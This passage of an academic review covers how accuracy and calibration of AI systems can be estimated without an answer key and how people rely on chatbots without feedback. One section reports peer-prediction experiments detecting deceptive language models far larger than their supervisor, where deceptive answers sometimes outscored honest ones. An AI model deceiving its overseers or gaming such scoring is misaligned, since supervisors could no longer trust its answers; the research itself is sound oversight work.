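*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) examined disagreement over how to classify political texts, for example whether a speech uses moral rhetoric. The researchers took tasks from 14 published studies, with 100 texts each, and gave the same written rules to 13 language models and three doctoral students. Two randomly chosen models disagreed on 8% or 9% of the texts on which all three students agreed. They disagreed on about a quarter of the texts on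 which the students differed.

The researchers attribute much of this to ambiguity in the texts or the rules. Difficult texts could also divide both people and models, so the pattern alone doesn't show that ambiguity was the cause. But when the researchers wrote clearer rules for one task, agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models also came closer to the people's answers. The texts hadn't changed, so vague rules must have caused a good part of the original disagreement.

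Clearer rules don't necessarily make judgments more accurate, however. A rule that counted any speech containing the word "duty" as moral rhetoric would produce near-perfect agreement but measure moral rhetoric poorly. Similarly, a court could make AI systems agree about bail by telling them to detain everyone with a previous conviction.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range where ambiguity remains. If 30 of 100 speeches clearly use moral rhetoric and another 20 could reasonably be read either way, the share is between 30% and 50%. They use disagreement among models to find the ambiguous texts, but models can also agree on a reading that people could reasonably dispute. So they also have researchers check a random sample of texts for ambiguity, including some on which every model agreed.

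## Estimating accuracy and calibration without an answer key

A doctor with several opinions on each patient and no answer key can still count how often each pair of opinions agrees. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to use several observers' answers to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knew the true answers. The algorithm starts with a guess at the error rates, uses it to work out which answers are probably true, uses those answers to improve the error rates, and repeats until the figures settle.

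If this works for AI systems, users could match their trust to a system's accuracy without ever seeing a correct answer. Whether it works depends on what users can assume about the systems' errors.

### Accuracy from agreement

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, solve the simplest case, in which three systems answer the same yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. It helps to write a system's accuracy as *p* = (1 + *x*)/2, so that *x* is 1 for a perfect system, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a system that is always wrong. Two systems agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is:

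*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = (1 + *x*₁*x*₂)/2

This rearranges to 2*a*₁₂ − 1 = *x*₁*x*₂. With only two systems, there is one equation and two unknowns. Agreement on 68% of questions fits two systems that are each 80% accurate, but it also fits one that is 90% accurate and one that is 72.5% accurate. A third system brings the total to three equations and three unknowns, with the solution:

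*x*₁² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1)

If every pair agrees on 68% of questions, each bracket is 0.36, so *x*² is 0.36, *x* is 0.6 and each system is 80% accurate. The systems can also differ in accuracy. Agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

However, *x* could also be −0.6, which would make each system only 20% accurate. Three systems that are wrong 80% of the time agree exactly as often as three that are right 80% of the time, and asking more questions wouldn't tell them apart. Platanios and colleagues therefore assume that every system does better than chance. Most people would accept this assumption for mammograms, but a sceptic about moral advice wouldn't, because the sceptic doubts that the advisors are any better than chance.

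### When systems make the same mistakes

Without independence, the agreement rate also depends on how often both systems are wrong:

*a*₁₂ = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *e*₁₂ is the share of questions that both get wrong. Suppose three systems are each 80% accurate, but every pair fails together on 15% of questions instead of the 4% expected under independence. Each pair then agrees on 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 90% of questions. Someone who assumed independence would calculate that *x*² is 0.8 and conclude that the systems are about 95% accurate.

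Leading AI models do share mistakes far more often than independent systems would, which can also lead people to defer to them when they shouldn't. Suppose a doctor who is 85% accurate acts as the third judge alongside two of these systems. Her errors are independent of theirs, so she agrees with each of them 71% of the time, while they agree with each other 90% of the time. The formula then estimates her accuracy at about 73% and theirs at about 95%. She would defer to systems that are less accurate than she is, because they share mistakes with each other and not with her.

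Platanios and colleagues tested their methods on classifiers that decided whether a phrase belonged to a category such as rivers or beverages. The classifiers used different kinds of evidence, such as spelling and nearby verbs, but pairs of them still made errors together about nine times as often as independent classifiers would. The three-classifier formula's estimates differed from the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, which is a lot because in several categories every classifier's true error rate was below 10%.

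They also tried a weaker assumption, that the classifiers' errors were as close to independent as the agreement rates allowed. Many combinations of error rates fit the same agreement rates, and this assumption let them choose one. With four classifiers, it reduced the average miss to 0.5 points and ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. On a harder task, matching brain scans to the passage of a novel that someone was reading, the average miss was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

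These are good results, but choosing the least dependent solution works only if the truth is close to it. For the three systems that agree 90% of the time, this method would still estimate 95% accuracy, because independent errors fit those agreement rates perfectly. Adding more systems can reveal patterns that independence can't explain, but only if the systems don't all share the same flaw. *CARE* (2026) analyses a related problem in methods that assume different judges' scores are correlated only because they reflect the answer's quality. If the judges also all favour long answers, such a method may partly measure length.

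### Asking one system many times

A user with only one system might treat its repeated answers as separate opinions. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* with a latent-class model, which follows Dawid and Skene in treating the true answer as hidden and estimating it together with the error rates. Seven AI models judged whether responses to reasoning questions were correct, rating each response ten times. Combining the seven models with three prompts and two question sets gave 42 settings. Zhang and Martinez then compared the estimates with human labels that the latent-class model never saw.

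On the set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, ten ratings contained only as much information as one or two independent ones. The standard latent-class model assumes the ratings are independent, and it underestimated the judges' errors in all 42 settings. Such a model estimates high accuracy for a judge that accepts the same wrong response ten times out of ten, and more ratings wouldn't fix this.

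Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between ratings. The new model did much better, but its success depended on what they call the acceptance gap:

Acceptance gap = share of correct responses accepted − share of incorrect responses accepted

A judge that accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones has a gap of 0.7. The table shows how well the new model did at different gaps. AUC measures how well the model ranked correct responses above incorrect ones, and the last column gives the average error in its estimate of the share of responses that were correct.

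| Acceptance gap | Settings | AUC | Error in estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Above 0.8** | 10 | 0.96 | 3 points |
| **0.5 to 0.8** | 13 | 0.85 | 5 points |
| **0.2 to 0.5** | 5 | 0.70 | 12 points |
| **Below 0.2** | 14 | 0.48 | 34 points |

The method therefore fails when the judge's error rates are too high, which is when a user most needs to know them. In seven settings the gap was zero or negative, and the model ranked incorrect responses above correct ones. In all seven, the judge had no reference answer and was judging the harder set of questions. Advice that nobody can check resembles those settings more than the ones where the method did well.

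A few correct labels made the estimated share of correct responses more accurate, but didn't make it easier to tell which of the other responses were correct. When the researchers revealed the truth for 10% of the responses, the average error in that estimate fell from 12 points to 3 where the gap was positive, and from 27 to 4 where it wasn't. They chose the labelled responses to match the true proportions, so a random sample would help somewhat less. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small set of trusted examples, after finding that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the judges' shared errors.

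### What disagreement rules out

Some conclusions about accuracy need no assumption about how errors are related. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, asks which accuracies are logically possible given the experts' observed answers. Two experts who disagree about a question can't both be 100% accurate, because at least one of them got it wrong. If they agree on every question, their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

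When two systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 32% of questions, their accuracy averages 50% on those questions and anywhere from 0% to 100% on the rest, so their overall average accuracy is between 16% and 84%. The same limits hold for the average accuracy of three systems if every pair disagrees on 32% of questions.

| Agreement between every pair | Accuracy if errors are independent and better than chance | Average accuracy with neither assumption |
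|---|---|---|
| **68%** | 80% | 16% to 84% |
| **90%** | 95% | 5% to 95% |
| **100%** | 100% | 0% to 100% |

So when the systems agree more, the accuracy estimate that assumes independence rises, and logic alone can rule out less. In each row, that estimate is also close to the highest possible accuracy.

Corrada-Emmanuel uses this logic to build alarms that go off when no possible answer key would let every judge meet a required standard. In one example, two judges compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. A panel of researchers chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and called 10 ties, while GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that whatever the correct answers were, the judges couldn't both have been more than 46% accurate in every category, so requiring 50% would set off the alarm.

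That limit is too low. Suppose the first answer was actually better in 6 pairs, the second was better in 15, and 4 were ties. GPT-4 could then have been right on 4, 15 and 3 of these, and the panel on 5, 10 and 4, so both would have been right on at least two-thirds of every category. Two-thirds is the highest standard that both could have met. Measured against human experts' votes, each judge fell below 50% in one category, but the totals alone aren't enough to show this.

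The mistake is in the example and doesn't affect the logic. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) explains that a correctly calculated alarm never goes off falsely, even if the judges' errors are correlated. The alarm can't identify which judge is at fault or detect mistakes that all the judges share, and it works only if a correct answer exists. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same test to the human experts who write answer keys. For example, if two experts agree on only 80% of cases, their average accuracy can't be above 90%.

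### Improving calibration with a second model

Calibration is harder to estimate than accuracy in one respect, because it requires knowing how often a system is right at each level of confidence. Labels from one imperfect expert may not be enough to estimate it if the expert's accuracy is unknown. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an example in which one expert's labels fit two possibilities equally well. The system's stated probabilities are off by an average of 12.5 percentage points if the expert is right 80% of the time, and by 15.6 points if the expert is right 90% of the time.

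Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, replace the expert with a second model whose probabilities they assume are calibrated. This reference model can be much less informative than the model they want to improve. In their example, a strong model predicts whether investments will double in value. It gives half of them a 10% chance and the other half 70%, for an average of 40%. The reference model gives every investment a 50% chance. If the reference is calibrated, half the investments will double, so the strong model's average is too low.

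Two models are mutually calibrated if some set of outcomes would make both of them calibrated. No such set exists in this example. Kong and colleagues prove that the strong model can be improved with a guarantee exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated. The method is to make the smallest change to the strong model's probabilities that makes the two models mutually calibrated. To reduce squared error, the 10% and 70% in the example become 20% and 80%.

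Suppose 30% of the first group and 70% of the second actually double. The first group's new probability is closer to the true rate, but the second group's probability was exactly right before and is now 10 points too high. The average squared gap between the stated and true rates still falls, from 0.02 to 0.01. It falls by the same amount for any true rates that average 50%, so the average gap is guaranteed to shrink, but the gap for each group is not.

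If the reference had given every investment a 40% chance of doubling, the models would not have contradicted each other and the method would have changed nothing. The strong model could still have been miscalibrated. If 40% of the investments in each group had doubled, its 10% and 70% predictions would both have been badly wrong.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on three families of small language models. In each family, the strong model had been trained to follow instructions, which tends to make models more accurate but overconfident, and the reference was the version before that training. The adjustment used no labels and cut the strong models' calibration error by over 40% on common benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B on one set of exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 12.7 percentage points to 3.5, while accuracy stayed at about 82.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B,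 the gap fell from 25.3 points to 13.4, which is still large.

The method assumes that the reference is calibrated and can't confirm it. If the strong model in the investment example had been calibrated and the reference miscalibrated, the same adjustment would have made the strong model worse. Kong and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the reference's calibration error is small compared with the contradiction between the models. They knew that their reference models were better calibrated because they had exam questions with correct answers. That record, too, may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

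A trial is sometimes a better reference than another model. The earlier trial of treatments A and B showed that between 20% and 50% of patients would recover on A but not on B. If a system estimates this probability for each of a group of similar patients and its estimates average 65%, it must be overconfident, because the true share can't be above 50%.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

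Peer prediction, a technique that economists developed for getting honest reports from people when nobody can verify them, doesn't try to estimate accuracy at all. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A small model, which they call the expert, tries to predict one model's answer before and after reading another's. The second model's score is how much its answer helped:

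Score = log Pr(first model's answer | second model's answer) − log Pr(first model's answer)

If the expert gives the first model's actual answer a 40% probability and raises this to 60% after reading the second model's answer, the score is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the second answer is misleading and the probability falls to 20%, the score is about −0.69. The method assumes that an answer from a model that understands the question can help predict both correct answers and likely mistakes, and that a deceptive or empty answer helps less.

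Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no model can expect a better score by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. If their starting beliefs differ, this remains approximately true when the pool of models is large and varied enough. The theorems are about honesty, and a model can honestly report a mistaken belief. If other models share its mistake, its answer may even help predict theirs.

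The experiments covered about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects. Small models that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models five to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times larger than the expert, which is encouraging for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. But in one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two models were deceptive. The method performed better with a weaker expert.

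The correlation between the scores and accuracy varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The scores are also relative, so they can rank two systems without showing whether either deserves much trust. A court could not safely use them to choose an advisor on contested cases, because the method seems to work best on questions whose answers people can often check anyway.

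### Comparing an AI system with what it replaces

An organisation may not need to know how accurate an AI system is if it only has to decide whether to replace an existing process. Chen and colleagues call the relevant quantity marginal risk:

Marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the existing process

Their framework, *MARIA*, compares the two on measures that need no answer key. Some concern predictability, such as whether a system answers a reworded question the same way. Others concern capability, including benchmark scores and speed, or the results of games in which two systems try to persuade or predict each other.

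They applied part of the framework to an organisation in which two people score each application and a third steps in if the scores are too far apart. The organisation was considering replacing one of the two with a language model. The model's scores were stable, but it agreed with human reviewers less than the reviewers agreed with each other, and it may have slightly favoured large vendors. It saved time but created new security risks, such as applications containing hidden instructions to the model.

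These findings would help a manager decide what to monitor, but they don't show which process makes more mistakes. The model might disagree with the reviewers because it is worse than they are, or because it avoids a mistake they share. Chen and colleagues also assume that the risks of the existing process are tolerable, which is hard to defend if nobody has ever measured them.

A difference in risk is easier to establish when the unknown part cancels out, as it did in the bail trial described earlier. The unknown part doesn't cancel out when an organisation compares agreement rates or benchmark scores.

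### Which definitions of calibrated reliance these methods rescue

Estimating accuracy without an answer key helps most with Lee and See's standard, which says that a person's trust should match a system's capability. Users can meet this standard without an answer key if they have at least three judges that are better than chance and whose errors are close to independent. Systems that use different methods might qualify, but three leading language models probably wouldn't. When independence is doubtful, how often the judges agree still narrows the range of their possible accuracy, but the range is usually too wide to guide trust.

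Resolution, which requires only that trust rise and fall with capability, is a little easier to achieve. Platanios and colleagues ranked their classifiers correctly even when the estimated error rates were somewhat off. Peer prediction can also rank systems in some subjects. But shared mistakes can reverse a ranking too, as they did for the doctor who was 85% accurate.

Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance and Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark require the probability that each party is right in a given kind of case. Kong and colleagues' method can improve a system's stated probabilities if users have good reason to think the reference is calibrated. The doctor also needs a probability for her own answer, which she could estimate by including herself among the judges. She doesn't always need exact figures. If she is 60% accurate and the system is 80% accurate, an estimate of 95% for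 the system would still lead her to make the right choice and follow its answer, though with too much confidence.

RAIR and RSR depend on whether each answer is correct, which none of these methods reveals. With good enough probabilities, a researcher could still estimate both for a batch of decisions. In the earlier example, a doctor disagreed with a system on 50 scans and switched to its answer on 23. If the system had a 78% chance of being right on each of those 23 and a 44% chance on each of the other 27, it would be right on about 18 of the 23 and 12 of the 27, giving a RAIR of about 0.6 and an RSR of about 0.75. But those probabilities would have to be accurate separately for the scans where the doctor switched and the scans where she didn't. A system can be calibrated overall without meeting that condition, and checking for it would normally take an answer key.

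## How people rely on AI when they never learn whether it was right

People can be told to follow their evidence about an AI system, or to defer to it when it is more likely to be right than they are, but this advice is only useful if they can follow it. Researchers can test whether they can by asking participants questions with known answers and never revealing those answers to them. The participants are then in much the same position as the doctor choosing between A and B, but the researchers can score every decision.

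These experiments can't fully reproduce questions that nobody can answer. People may notice a bad argument about physics because they can check its steps, but checking is much harder when an AI system recommends jailing a defendant. So participants who can tell good advice from bad in an experiment may not be able to do so in contested cases, and those who can't would probably do no better there.

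### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 123, 128, 420 and 386 people. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will be half as big as it is on day 10 (the answer is day 9). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a chatbot, and answered each of the five again.

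The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often participants switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

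| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: least confident answer** | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **2: least confident answer** | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **3: confident, correct answer** | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| **3: confident, correct answer** | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| **4: confident answer, right or wrong** | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

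People who received feedback relied much more on a chatbot that had been right. Among those who received none, the difference (38% versus 48%) was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. The third experiment assigned feedback at random, so differences between groups of participants are unlikely to explain the result.

In that experiment, participants had answered the final question correctly with about 95% confidence, so switching always meant giving up a correct answer. By the outcome-based standard, the 67% who followed a previously helpful chatbot over-relied on it. But when participants in these experiments were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time, and the chatbot had just been right four times out of four, including twice when it disagreed with them. Following it was therefore the better choice, and would count as appropriate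 under Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard.

People relied heavily on chatbots from the start, though Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin wary and gain trust as a chatbot proved itself. In the fourth experiment, which compared chatbots with human advisors, people who disagreed with their advisor in the first conversation accepted the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. Feedback mainly taught people to rely less on chatbots that made mistakes, so without it they had little reason to stop relying on them.

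Without feedback, people's reliance generally didn't change with experience either. The exception was a group in the third experiment whose chatbot was always right. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded them 65% of the time in the first conversation and 100% of the time in the fourth. But the 100% comes from only 18 disagreements, and the rate fell to 38% on the final question.

### What people noticed without feedback

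Participants without feedback were somewhat sensitive to whether the chatbot was right. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% of the time if it was false. Yet people who had rejected false answers were just as willing to follow the same chatbot on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

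An evidentialist would say they ignored evidence they had. Suppose the earlier user, who is right 60% of the time, thinks an AI system is equally likely to be 90% or 50% accurate. It answers a yes-or-no question, and after hearing its argument she is still 90% sure the answer is wrong. If her confidence is justified and her errors are independent of the system's, the chance that the system is 90% accurate should fall from 50% to 26%, and its expected accuracy from 70% to 61%. A second disagreement like this would lower its expected accuracy to 55%, below her own 60%, so she should start deciding alone.

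The sensitivity seems to have come from the chatbot's arguments. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint with the chatbot's answer. Without feedback, they were about as likely to accept a false hint as a true one (32% and 25%). On the final question, hints changed people's minds 17% of the time overall, compared with 42% for conversations. Refusing to hear an AI system's arguments therefore makes someone harder to mislead, but also takes away a chance to notice the system's mistakes.

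These results may not hold for everyday use. The participants without feedback were all students at one American university, had no financial incentive to be accurate, and had only five short conversations. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade them. A chatbot that is wrong without being instructed to persuade might hedge or contradict itself, which would give users more evidence of its mistakes.

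Participants also couldn't use how often the chatbot agreed with them to tell whether it was always right or always wrong. In both cases, the experiments had it agree with each participant on two of the first four questions and disagree on the other two. Outside the laboratory, people can count agreements, and they often seem to judge advisors this way.

### Trusting advisors who agree with you

Pescetelli and Yeung tested this in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2019), using virtual advisors with human faces and voices. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. They then heard an advisor's opinion and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time.

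One experiment with 46 people varied accuracy and agreement separately. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one advisor agreed with the participant on 80% of trials and the other on 60%. When participants received feedback, both accuracy and agreement affected their trust ratings, but accuracy had the larger effect. Without feedback, the ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy still had a small effect on how far the advice moved people's answers, but agreement had a larger one.

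One of the advisors was right only 60% of the time but often agreed with participants. It agreed on about 79% of the trials they got right and 83% of those they got wrong, so its agreement was slight evidence that they were wrong.

People use agreement to judge AI systems too. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether speed-dating participants wanted to see their dates again, with advice from one of three versions of a model. The first 20 cases were chosen because people in a pilot study had been confident about them. In these cases, the versions agreed with most people in the pilot 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, but all three were right 70% of the time. Everyone then saw ten harder cases with identical advice. They received no feedback in either set of cases.

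People whose model had matched the confident majority every time switched to its advice more often than people whose model had matched it 40% of the time, by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49). They also ended up agreeing with the model more often (*d* = 0.34). Matching the majority increased reliance both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

The model that disagreed most was more informative for someone who answered as the majority did. The majority was right in 14 of the 20 cases. The model that always agreed repeated all 14 correct answers and all six mistakes, so its agreement didn't help distinguish them. The model that agreed 40% of the time was right in all eight cases where it agreed and in six of the 12 where it disagreed. Only someone with the answer key could know that its agreement was such a reliable sign of a correct answer in these cases.

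Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 people, telling them the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases but not which answers were right. With this figure, people's past agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect on how much they relied on it. They relied more on a model described as 80% accurate than on one described as 50% accurate.

### When agreement is a good guide

How often an advisor agrees with a user can be a sensible guide to the advisor's accuracy if the user is right more than half the time and the two make independent errors. By the earlier formula for agreement between two systems, a user who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions should agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of them and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. After about 300 questions with each, she would have a 98% chance of ranking them correctly by counting agreements. If she were right only half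 the time, she would agree with every advisor equally often, so counting agreements would not help her rank them.

She can learn faster by paying more attention to the questions she is sure about. Suppose she is right on 95% of those and on 55% of the rest. A perfect advisor would agree with her on 95% of the questions she is sure about, and a 70% accurate one on 68%. On the rest, the rates would be 55% and 52%, which are almost impossible to tell apart. Pescetelli and Yeung found evidence that people weight agreement by confidence. When advisors' errors were independent of participants' errors, more accurate advisors influenced participants more, even without feedback.

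This requires people's confidence to reflect their accuracy. On the questions Jones and colleagues used, only 55% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were correct, so a perfect advisor would have agreed with 55% of those answers and an advisor who was always wrong would have agreed with 45%. Many of the questions were tricky, so confidence may be a better guide on other questions, but people can't find out whether it is if nobody can check the answers.

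Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found much weaker effects of agreement. They asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, and arranged for a model to agree with each person on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. More agreement didn't consistently increase reliance. Participants were right in only 45% of the hard cases, so the model's agreement with them was almost no evidence of its accuracy, and ignoring that agreement was reasonable. But more agreement made people who received no feedback more confident in their own predictions, even though it was equally weak evidence that those predictions were right.

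Shared bias is a more serious problem, because it makes a bad advisor look good. In another experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung used three advisors who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the advisor who agreed most often when they were already confident. With feedback, participants rated that advisor lowest and preferred one who tended to confirm correct answers they were unsure about. In the researchers' computer simulations of larger groups, agents without feedback came to trust others who shared their initial bias.

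The cue also fails when an AI system is much better than its user. As with McGrath's moral advisors, a user who judges the system by her own answers will count most of her own mistakes as the system's. Giving more weight to the answers she is confident in helps only if she can tell which of her answers are good.

### When an AI confirms a mistake

The trivia tournaments Gor and colleagues ran also show that agreement from an AI can lead people to keep a wrong answer. In one part of the game, teams of experienced players gave an answer, saw answers from two AI systems, and then chose a final one. When teams started with a wrong answer and at least one AI had the right one, they failed to adopt the right answer only 3.9% of the time. When one AI confirmed their wrong answer, the failure rate rose to 64.5%.

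The teams may still have been right to give weight to agreement, because trivia questions have many possible wrong answers and a matching answer is usually good evidence. The 64.5% figure covers only cases where the matching answer was wrong, which the teams couldn't know at the time. The teams also saw results as they played, unlike a doctor who never learns which treatment was better. The comparison is observational, so harder questions may explain part of the increase.

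### What the standards can ask of one person

We can grade these participants by the outcome-based standard, but it would be unfair to require them to meet it, because those who followed a chatbot with a perfect record couldn't have known that its next answer was false. Reliabilism requires a reliable process, but without feedback, participants followed always-right and always-wrong chatbots about equally often, so the accuracy of their final answers depended largely on which chatbot the researchers had given them. We can expect individuals to choose a system that competent people have tested, but we usually can't expect them to discover its reliability by using it.

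An evidentialist can expect more of users. They can write down their own answer before seeing the system's, as participants did in all these experiments, so that they notice when they disagree. They can also trust a system less after catching an apparent mistake, and give little weight to its agreement if they and the system may share a bias. It would be less fair to expect knowledge of a subject to protect them. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder.

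Under decision theory, people should act on their own estimates, whether or not those are accurate. Participants may not always have done so. In the first experiment, 61% of people whose chatbot had been wrong four times in a row still followed it on the next question. In a survey at the end, this group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. Some may have judged the new argument on its merits, but they knew from feedback that the chatbot had made four mistakes, which gave them reason to distrust that argument too. It might help people to decide how much weight the system deserves before they hear its argument. This might also help someone who uses a cautious rule such as maxmin because the system's accuracy is ambiguous.

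People find it hard to ignore advice after reading it, even when they can't check it. In the third experiment, 44% of people who talked to a chatbot without feedback gave up a correct answer they had been very confident in. A sceptic who wants users to give uncheckable advice no weight may be more realistic in asking them not to consult the system at all, though they would then lose its good advice too.

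Institutions can give people some of the feedback they lack. Jones and colleagues found that four questions with feedback were enough to make people rely less on a bad chatbot. In the trivia tournaments studied by Gor and colleagues, teams saw results, and the rate at which they chose the right AI when the two disagreed rose from 27% to 75%. A hospital could mix old cases with known diagnoses into doctors' work and show them the answers afterwards. Doctors would learn when to trust the system on diagnoses, but they would still have to judge whether what they learned applied to the choice between A and B.
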